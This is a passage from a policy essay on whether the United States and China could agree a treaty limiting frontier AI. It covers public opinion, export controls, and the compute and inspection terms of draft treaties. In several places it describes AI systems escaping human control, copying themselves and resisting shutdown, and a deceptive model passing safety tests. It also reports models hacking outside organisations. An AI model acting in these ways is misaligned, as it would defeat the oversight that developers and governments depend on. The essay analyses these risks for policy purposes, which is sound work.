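| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after adjustment |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, on the edge of significance after adjustment | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after adjustment | +0.07, not significant |

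Only the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harm supports the distraction theory, and it appeared in the second survey but not in the larger third one. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. In a University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi concluded that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim. But Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, so their results cannot show how diplomats divide their time. People who read five headlines and fill in a questionnaire can worry about two things at once, whereas a foreign ministry has a limited number of negotiators and a summit has a limited agenda.

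Extinction risk and present harms may compete for policymakers' attention, though extinction risk has sometimes lost. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* (2025) observed that policymakers had moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, after two years of conferences on AI safety. The commentary welcomed the change because resources were limited, but insisted that governments still needed to understand the long-term threat. Lawmakers do not seem to have neglected present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor counted 700 AI-related bills in American state legislatures in 2024, dozens of which passed.

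Warnings about extinction may even be a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy groups, concluded that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. People became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is awkward for treaty advocates, because addressing most of these harms doesn't require a treaty.

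### Why present harms lead to domestic law

A country that forbids discriminatory hiring software gets most of the benefit even if no other country does the same, because the employer and the victim are usually both within reach of its courts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe nuclear power stations because the people living near a station would suffer first from an accident and could punish their own politicians. They expect most AI accidents to be similarly local. Their case against extraordinary measures does not extend to ordinary regulation, such as laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs, as noted in Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship.

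A government needs a treaty when it cannot protect its people by acting alone. A pathogen designed abroad would cross its borders, and so might an AI system that had escaped its operators. Some present harms, such as fraud, also cross borders. After fallout from the Chernobyl reactor reached much of Europe, states agreed to notify and assist one another in nuclear accidents, but they did not agree to limit reactors. The Council of Europe's convention on AI deals with present harms, but mostly by obliging each party to act within its own jurisdiction.

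A critic who wants governments to concentrate on present harms is usually asking for domestic law. But some reasons for a treaty do not depend on the risk of extinction. An engineered pandemic that killed millions without threatening humanity's survival would still be an international problem, and governments could try to keep dangerous models from terrorists without taking a position on superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have suppliers stop bioterrorists from buying the materials they need. Even then, a buyer turned away in one country could try another, and they list more international cooperation among the measures worth taking whatever AI turns out to be.

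### Whether the warnings serve the companies

In September 2026, people at the leading laboratories issued warnings of extinction in quick succession. Benthall noted that the warnings arrived as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI's destruction of humanity a story that the industry itself has imposed. Such a warning can help a company by advertising the power of its product and by making foreign competitors look like a threat to everyone's safety. It may also lead to licensing rules that only large firms can afford.

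In *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), written for Chatham House, Alex Krasodomski took the more limited position that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become an excuse for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. His concern has some basis in the company's own proposals. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic described Chinese leadership in AI as among the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), the company wanted tighter controls on chip exports, less access for Chinese laboratories to American models, and an effort to promote American AI abroad. The newspaper belongs to China's science ministry and has its own interests, but its reaction suggests how Chinese officials might receive a non-proliferation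 treaty that an American company had recommended.

Self-interest does not explain all the warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Franzen recounts. Promotion is an unlikely motive for such an accusation. Benthall acknowledges that the founders of several AI laboratories held these fears long before they had shares to sell. A self-interested warning can also be true. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, an article for the Indian outlet Newslaundry, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) allow that the executives who now favour slowing down may be serving themselves, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

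The charge is more useful as a test of remedies. A rule that stops newcomers from training frontier models but leaves the leaders alone would greatly benefit those leaders, while a ceiling that also binds them would cost them money. Krasodomski seems to have the second kind of remedy in mind. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), he urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, with support from both the United States and China.

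Experts no longer divide neatly into believers and sceptics, and convincing people that AI is dangerous will not by itself convince them to support a treaty. In *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, Klein, Kerry and colleagues (2026) brought together 19 scholars from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on two questions that people can answer independently. Krasodomski takes the danger seriously and wants international rules. Kapoor and Narayanan think the extreme danger is speculative and non-proliferation is harmful, yet they favour audits and disclosure. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) rejects their reasoning, arguing that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first and still be unlike anything before, but it calls for the West to keep control of the technology and not to slow its defensive work.

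### Who would be left out

The complaint about access has a long history in nuclear politics. Critics of the NPT say its two classes of member divide the world into haves and have-nots. India never joined, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, published an article called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales of nuclear goods. Developing countries inside the NPT have complained ever since that such controls obstruct the civilian trade the treaty promised them.

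No draft AI treaty exists, so there is only indirect evidence of how developing countries would respond to one, but their priorities at the UN are fairly clear. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by China and more than 140 other states, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A country with that goal has reason to resist a rule that reserves the best systems for those who already have them. It would also lose more than it did under the NPT, because most governments that renounced nuclear weapons had no plans to build any, whereas AI is useful in hospitals and ministries.

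Defenders of a treaty can point out that nearly every country joined the NPT despite its unequal terms, in part because a state without the bomb is safer when its neighbours have none. Poor countries would suffer from an AI catastrophe they had no part in causing. A narrow treaty could restrict only the few most dangerous systems and compensate countries outside the club with hosted access to advanced models. Countries could also set up a joint research organisation, the "CERN for AI" that Elliot Jones discusses in an essay in Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (2024).

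Hosted access is a weak form of compensation because the host can withdraw it. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University (2026). Customers who lose a hosted model have nothing left to run, whereas a country that has bought a reactor at least keeps it. Their natural alternative to a hosted model is an open-weight one, which a non-proliferation treaty would probably restrict.

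The treaty could make access a legal right and specify when a host may suspend it. It could also limit what the leading powers build for themselves, which would address more of the complaint than any promise of access. But those powers would have to accept restraint while still competing with each other.

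## The view that no power can stop while its rival continues

Many American officials and security analysts think that neither of the leading powers can risk holding back on AI while the other continues. A government could believe that an advanced system might escape human control and still refuse to slow down, because it expects its rival to take the lead and build the same system anyway.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom the Trump administration chose to lead its AI talks with China, told a public event on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). On the same day, he told an audience at the conservative outlet Breitbart that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*,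 2026). One of his examples was the $1.5 trillion defence budget (华侨网, *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了*, 2026).

### The case against stopping alone

The argument assumes that leadership in AI brings a large military and economic advantage, and that a country that loses the lead may never catch up. It also assumes that the rival will not stop, or will only pretend to. If these assumptions are correct, a country that pauses alone gives up a great deal and makes the world little safer. Bessent put the American lead over China at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*, so a six-month pause could erase that lead.

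People who want to slow AI down accept much of this reasoning. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and called for ways to coordinate a slowdown between laboratories in several countries. Its conclusion was the opposite of Bessent's. If stopping alone is futile, it argued, laboratories need a way to stop together and to check that the others have stopped.

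A joint pause ought to appeal to Washington in one respect, because it would freeze the race while the United States is ahead. It would appeal less to China for the same reason, unless Chinese firms could use the time to catch up in chips. American officials would then object. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees two possible readings of Bessent's remark. Chinese cooperation might change his mind, or he might refuse to slow down whatever China did. President Trump has given some support to the second reading by raising an objection that a Chinese promise to slow down would not remove. When he met President Xi Jinping at the White House in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

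Bessent also thinks China is negotiating only because the United States is ahead. He said this to CNBC during the Beijing summit in May, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the Chinese would discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", according to an article on Senator Banks's website (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). But leverage leads to a treaty only if the country that has it is willing to give some of it up.

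The claim that nobody can pause is too strong if taken literally. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations. Both paused training, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. The US government kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Neither the companies nor the government waited for China to do the same. But a delay of a few weeks uses up little of a lead measured in months, and a laboratory can keep working on a model that it may not yet sell. Bessent's argument is stronger against a long halt in development, which some treaties would require.

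### Washington's objection to international control

The Trump administration also opposes international control of AI on principle. At a UN Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the United Nations' transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He argued that broad regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and increases the danger that people will use AI for tyranny. He preferred cooperation between sovereign governments, and exports of American AI to allies. AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026. His position would rule out an international agency with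 power over American laboratories, but not necessarily an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

Kratsios doubted the danger, listing "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations he thought were holding AI back. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* attributes the administration's position partly to that scepticism. American policy therefore combines two arguments that need different answers. Better evidence of loss of control might persuade a sceptic that the risk is real, but it would not persuade Bessent that China will stop.

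Leaders elsewhere reason similarly. At the same debate, the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, called for new international mechanisms to govern AI, but added that "malign actors are racing ahead" and that countries such as his had to invest in defensive uses of the technology.

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Gordon Goldstein (2026) doubts that China would join an agreement even if Washington wanted one. He agrees with Anthropic that self-improving AI could escape control, but points out that the company's plan for a slowdown never mentions China, perhaps the greatest barrier to it. In his account, the American lead rests mainly on better access to compute, and China is determined to close that gap. He thinks Beijing has shown interest in safeguards largely "to dull the U.S. edge".

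Goldstein offers little evidence about Chinese motives, and the motive he suggests does not exclude others. Chinese leaders could want to weaken the American lead and also fear an AI that nobody controls. Goldstein still thinks a collective effort by governments and companies is worth attempting, even if success is unlikely.

### Beijing's terms

In public, Chinese officials ask for international rules. At the Security Council debate, Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, said that AI must remain under human control and that the UN should play a central role in governing it. In the same speech, he objected to American technology controls. He urged countries to reject decoupling and "high fences around a small yard", an allusion to the Biden administration's name for its policy of tight controls on a few technologies, and warned against stretching the concept of national security.

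China has since launched its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. The Center for American Progress describes it as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on international AI supply chains. In his speech at the launch, Xi emphasised openness, which most observers took to mean open-weight models. Chinese companies give such models away, whereas the leading American laboratories keep their best ones private. In a passage that received less attention, Xi said that governments should take AI's risks seriously and "ensure that AI is always under human control", and he expressed some openness to cooperation on global governance.

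These two aims could conflict, because open models are central to China's AI strategy abroad. Some experts took Xi's comments on control as a hint that China might restrict its open models if they created security problems. Such restrictions would make some limits on proliferation acceptable to Beijing, but would also disappoint the developing countries to which China has promised access.

On 30 August 2026, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, set out conditions for the coming AI dialogue between China and the United States. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that the account often signals official thinking. The account said negotiators should distinguish between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", and insisted that all participants draw the line together.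 It also said the United States should prove that its rules bind its own companies before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks. It singled out Anthropic, and suggested that Washington first investigate such companies and have outsiders audit them.

Any treaty would need to distinguish security from competition. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to begin with a narrow definition of a security threat and expand it later. But many AI capabilities will be hard to classify. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find flaws in a power grid's, which gives its developer both a commercial lead and a potential weapon. China could dismiss an unwelcome limit as an attempt to win the competition, and the United States could defend any trade restriction as a matter of security.

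The Center for American Progress considers the demand about American companies mostly met. The US government has restricted releases of American models but exempted Chinese open-weight ones. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the July hack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028.

This assessment gives Washington too much credit. The administration has kept its framework for approving models secret, so Chinese officials cannot check how strictly it applies, and the audits have not begun. The June order against Anthropic was an export control, which Chinese officials could easily see as another technology barrier rather than a safety rule for an American firm.

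### How export controls erode trust

The United States strictly limits exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, with a rare exemption for Nvidia's H200, according to 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026). Fudan University interprets the exemption as a compromise between keeping some of the Chinese market and denying China a steady supply of computing power that could narrow the gap. American officials hardly deny wanting to keep their lead. Bessent has called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, a remark that several Chinese outlets have reported.

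Safety proposals from the same country are therefore easy to mistrust. In a May 2026 article, Anthropic urged the US government to slow China's AI development. Three weeks later it called for a coordinated international slowdown. A Chinese official who had read the article had reason to wonder whether the second proposal was also meant to slow China. Chinese commentators also object more broadly to talk of a Chinese AI threat, which a commentary translated in East View Press' *AI for Good* calls a new version of an old narrative about China in general.

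Chinese researchers are studying the dangers of AI despite China's suspicion of American motives. A column in the Jewish World Review reports that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. The columnist concludes that the hard part is persuading Chinese officials that AI safety is "not another name for holding China back". The growth in research is evidence of interest, but researchers do not decide whether the state will accept limits.

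Beijing uses export controls too. On 22 June 2026 it put ten American organisations on its control list, including the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Chinese exporters may no longer supply them with goods with both civilian and military uses, and nobody in other countries may pass on such goods from China. China also barred 46 American companies from government procurement in response to the Pentagon labelling Chinese technology firms as linked to the military. The next day Bessent warned that the United States would retaliate against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains", as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

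American officials, for their part, accuse Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one to copy its abilities. White House officials made the accusation publicly after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, and the government followed with a cybersecurity warning in September. The administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, but American technology companies objected. Officials who believe that Chinese firms copy American models could fear that an agreement opening American laboratories to inspection would help those firms copy more.

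The dispute over chips especially harms the prospects of a treaty because most proposals rely on controlling chips. Chinese negotiators would have to trust the United States to apply evenly a restriction it had used to stay ahead of them. The US controls may also make chips less useful for enforcing a treaty. According to Asia Times (2026), the consensus in China is that further restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If those firms build a complete supply chain at home, inspectors will no longer be able to track its chips through a few foreign suppliers.

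Chip access is also an obvious thing for Washington to offer in exchange for Chinese limits on frontier AI. But the American lead depends on chips, so this is probably the concession officials such as Bessent would least like to make.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, leaving export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. Limiting the talks this way could help officials get through an early meeting. But a non-proliferation treaty would have to address all three subjects, since it would govern who may buy the chips and who may obtain the models.

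Defenders of the controls can reply that a China with equal computing power would have even less reason to accept limits. The talks so far don't show which side is right. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and it achieved nothing. A Townhall columnist blames a lack of American leverage, but thinks the United States has since gained it. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the make-up of the delegations, and want senior officials to bring real technical experts with them.

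Each side also sees the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. Bessent thinks China agreed to talk because it is behind. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for talks because it fears Beijing is gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Governments that believe this have a reason to keep racing, because a stronger position should bring better terms later.

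### Cooperation without trust

Supporters of an agreement say the two governments do not need to trust each other first. In May 2026 the Townhall columnist, who had been meeting Chinese officials, wrote that many of them complained about export controls but understood that a mutual threat could support cooperation "even when there is no trust". A couple of weeks earlier, three American policy researchers had gone to China to argue that loss of control was a shared problem (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026, *Ahead of Beijing*).

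The Center for American Progress bases the argument on the interests of the Chinese Communist Party. The party's central aim is to keep power, and it has suppressed any movement that might threaten its rule. An AI that caused chaos across the country could also threaten it. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders feel able to control their own laboratories and are more afraid of an American company rushing out a dangerous model under investor pressure. If so, they would want to know how Washington planned to prevent that, even if they neither liked nor trusted the US government.

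Washington has similar reasons to worry about accidents in China. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* points out that a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing would have effects around the world. The United States therefore has an interest in good safety practices at Chinese laboratories, even while it tries to outcompete them.

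The appeal to self-interest may fail because the American and Chinese governments could fear the same catastrophe and still disagree about who should slow down. If Chinese leaders think the danger comes mainly from American laboratories, they have a reason to demand restraint from the United States but not to restrain themselves. If American officials think the worst outcome is a Chinese lead, they will make the reverse demand. Self-interest will restrain either government only if that government also fears the catastrophe more than losing the race, a trade-off that game theorists have modelled.

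Some American commentators nevertheless believed that the balance had shifted by September 2026. *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026), a column from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, put the threat from frontier AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' meeting. A companion article, *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), was more guarded, though its full title adds "Don't count them out either." The case for an agreement also has supporters on the American right, where *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure a strong international agreement with Xi and end the "reckless competition".

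Self-interest gives rivals much more reason to accept some measures than others. At the Beijing summit in May, the two delegations discussed a protocol for keeping powerful models from terrorists. A channel for urgent warnings requires almost no sacrifice from either side, and Trump and Xi agreed to create one in September. The Center for American Progress had recommended such a channel, though it acknowledged that the two countries' existing hotlines have a mixed record. It also proposed a working group on pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development in coordination, without necessarily stopping it.

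More openness about accidents might reduce the fear that drives the race. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the Jewish World Review column, warns that leaders who cannot see what the other side is doing will assume it has sacrificed safety for speed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the United States could influence China by honestly showing what it has observed. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a technical briefing on the July hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, at which Chinese officials could ask questions.

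It also calls on both countries to publish their research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Bessent's logic hardly applies here, because a country that keeps a good method of control secret makes its rival more likely to build something uncontrollable. The United States might therefore gain from publishing even if China did not. The exception is research that also makes models more useful. Developers first studied training from human feedback partly as a safety technique, and it later helped make language models commercially successful. Governments would have to decide which methods they could share without helping their rival catch up.

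## The view that states must agree before a catastrophe

Advocates of an early treaty want governments to limit frontier AI before anyone has proved how dangerous it is. The leading powers would give up little by sharing safety research, but that would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

### Why waiting might be fatal

Their argument has four premises:

1. If people lose control of a superintelligence, they may never regain it.
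2. Nobody can reliably predict which system will be the first to escape human control.
3. AI advances faster than governments can negotiate a treaty and set up inspections.
4. The longer governments wait, the harder a treaty becomes to enforce.

If all four are true, governments that wait for proof will probably act too late, so they should agree on limits now.

The argument for agreeing before a catastrophe depends mainly on the claim that a loss of control could be permanent. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, that a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, which a nuclear weapon cannot do. He adds that the world has avoided nuclear disaster partly through luck, even with people in command of the weapons.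 The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty in November 2025 called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper concedes that humanity could probably survive most AI disasters, including wars and new biological weapons. Governments could learn from such a disaster and write rules afterwards. The case for acting first is therefore much stronger for superintelligence than for the other dangers a treaty might cover.

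AI is hard to predict because developers find out much of what a model can do only after they have trained it. Browne compares this with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Nobody has done such a reassuring calculation for superintelligence. That is a reason to ask developers for evidence of safety before they proceed, though it does not show that the danger is large.

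Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median estimates for when AI will be able to automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They also estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years, and inspectors would have far more places to search. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, warns in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that terrorists could eventually obtain the technology.

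Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI unacceptable, so their argument does not require certainty. They point out that governments act on far smaller risks in other industries. The US nuclear regulator, for example, set a goal of keeping a reactor's annual chance of core damage below one in 10,000. Sceptics would object that a figure for AI extinction, unlike one for reactors, is a personal judgment.

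Opponents dispute different parts of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first and third premises because they expect owners to switch off misbehaving systems early and society to adopt AI slowly. Kratsios dismisses existential risk altogether.

The Chatham House researchers could accept all four premises, but they doubt the argument's unstated assumption that governments will sign a treaty without a disaster to frighten them. Governments may wait even if waiting is reckless. Bessent could also accept the premises, but he does not believe that China would stop.

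### A ban on the road to superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's fifteen-article draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers know how to control it. It would limit computation as a substitute for limiting what AI systems can do.

The draft would bar developers from training any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need permission and would have to show inspectors their code and training data in advance. Below 10²², they could train freely. The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models, many of which are open-weight and so cannot be recalled. This limit would prevent large modifications.

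These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the proposed maximum. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and better methods will make models trained at the limit more capable over time.

The rule on chips follows from the limits on training. Anyone whose chips together exceed the power of 16 H100s, AI chips made by Nvidia, would have to keep them in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could still use their chips for permitted work. Governments would have 120 days to register all such clusters, would update the register at least every 90 days, and would give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

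The figure of 16 depends on how long a cluster needs to reach the training limits:

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registration date in the phased plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
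| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

The phased plan in the appendix contradicts the treaty text by giving owners of the smallest covered clusters two years to register, not 120 days. Two years may be more realistic, because Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find. But a cluster of just under 100 chips could complete a prohibited run in about four months, long before the two-year deadline. Whether inspectors could find hidden chips at all is also disputed.

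Limits on computing would fail if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less of it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed to about a seventh. The draft would therefore ban or control research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue.

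To enforce this, American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 researchers. They call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. A few people working on an unconventional approach with ordinary computers would be the hardest to detect.

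### What Washington and Beijing would have to accept

An executive council would govern the agreement. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

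A government that doubted the danger would find these terms very hard to accept. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. An American company would need Beijing's consent, and a Chinese company Washington's, to train a model with about one three-hundredth of the computing used for DeepSeek-V3. Under the draft, governments would take on most of the burdens at the start, so they would have to be fairly convinced of the danger before signing.

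The vetoes also weaken the treaty against the two countries that matter most. A member that suspected a secret data centre could request a challenge inspection. If the council agreed unanimously, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns. Inspectors would also stay at declared sites, but a rival that found evidence of an undeclared one might still have no agreed way to check it.

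Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and describe one possible path in six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of major training runs. In the third stage, governments would negotiate binding limits and test the inspection methods. The treaty itself would follow in the fourth. In the last two, the world would work on making superintelligence safe and eventually build it.

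A doubtful government could take the early steps without giving up much. The warning channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September is one of them. But the early steps do not limit what a laboratory may build, and governments could go no further for years. If the fourth premise is correct, the later stages would become harder to reach during that time.

### Outsiders and violators

A ban that covered only the leading AI countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, a developer in a third country might catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore also has to constrain countries that never sign it.

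Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to non-members. Sales of other advanced chips would also need authorisation, and the definition of these chips is broad enough to include the processors in ordinary phones and computers. Non-members could still rent AI chips in member countries under supervision, but members could end that access too. A country that joined would regain access to the hardware. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its legal status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for Taiwan like the one that lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities even though it is not a party to the NPT.

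Leaving the proposed treaty would be much harder than leaving the NPT. A country would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even then, other states could act against it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These terms are a response to North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

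If a country persisted, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had gone. It could not use the danger as a pretext to seize territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

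The attacking state would not need the council's permission, because the council reviews such actions only after they begin. Under the definitions, unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. A government could therefore cite a company's oversized training run as grounds for force.

### A treaty with a trigger

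A government might sign more readily if the treaty stopped AI development only after someone found a danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty on this principle. Most of the earlier proposals it reviews set a limit on training computation, ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. For comparison, the EU's AI Act starts to treat models as a systemic risk at 10²⁵.

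Scholefield and colleagues would have the AI safety institutes set and revise the threshold, and propose no figure themselves. Developers could still build models above it, but institutes or other public bodies would examine these models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and its handling of risk. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing power those customers used. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development paused.

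The rules would ideally cover military and civilian models, and the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. Several of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed make an exception for an international laboratory, but theirs does not.

A sceptical government could join without changing its mind. If the risk is negligible, as it believes, it can expect the institutes to find nothing and its companies to lose only some time and privacy, and if not, it will have a way to stop. But it would have to accept an expert body's future judgment, possibly about the most valuable model its companies have ever built.

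That judgment would then reopen the argument about danger. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model is not an unacceptable risk, but their proposal requires a pause only if the institutes determine that it is one. For many models, the institutes might be unable to reach either conclusion. The British institute has acknowledged that tests cannot certify a system as safe, and a model that passes a test for a dangerous ability, such as answering hard biology questions, may still be of little use to someone making a weapon. If the tests neither proved a danger nor ruled one out, a developer could argue against a pause while a rival government argued for one.

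The proposal also has no rule for institutes that disagree. An institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to trust its results. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote in March 2025, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. The institutes also answer to governments. An American institute deciding whether to halt the leading American model would face the pressure to stay ahead of China that Bessent describes, when that pressure was greatest.

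Negotiators could settle some of this in advance by agreeing on the tests and on what result would count as a failure. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion of tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether untrained people can make a biological weapon with a model's help. A comparable test for loss of control is harder to imagine, because a deceptive system might pass it.

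Scher and colleagues' reasoning also counts against a trigger. In their view, governments need to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they must control every use of it as well as all further training. In 2025, they judged that existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. The distinction between acting before and after is now less clear. Miotti recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. A treaty signed now would probably have to govern the use of some finished models, whichever design it followed.

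Scholefield and colleagues admit that people may respond only to concrete harm, which is close to the Chatham House view. They would therefore require companies to report harmful incidents and let the public report them too, so that smaller failures build support for a treaty before a large one occurs.

### The calls of September 2026

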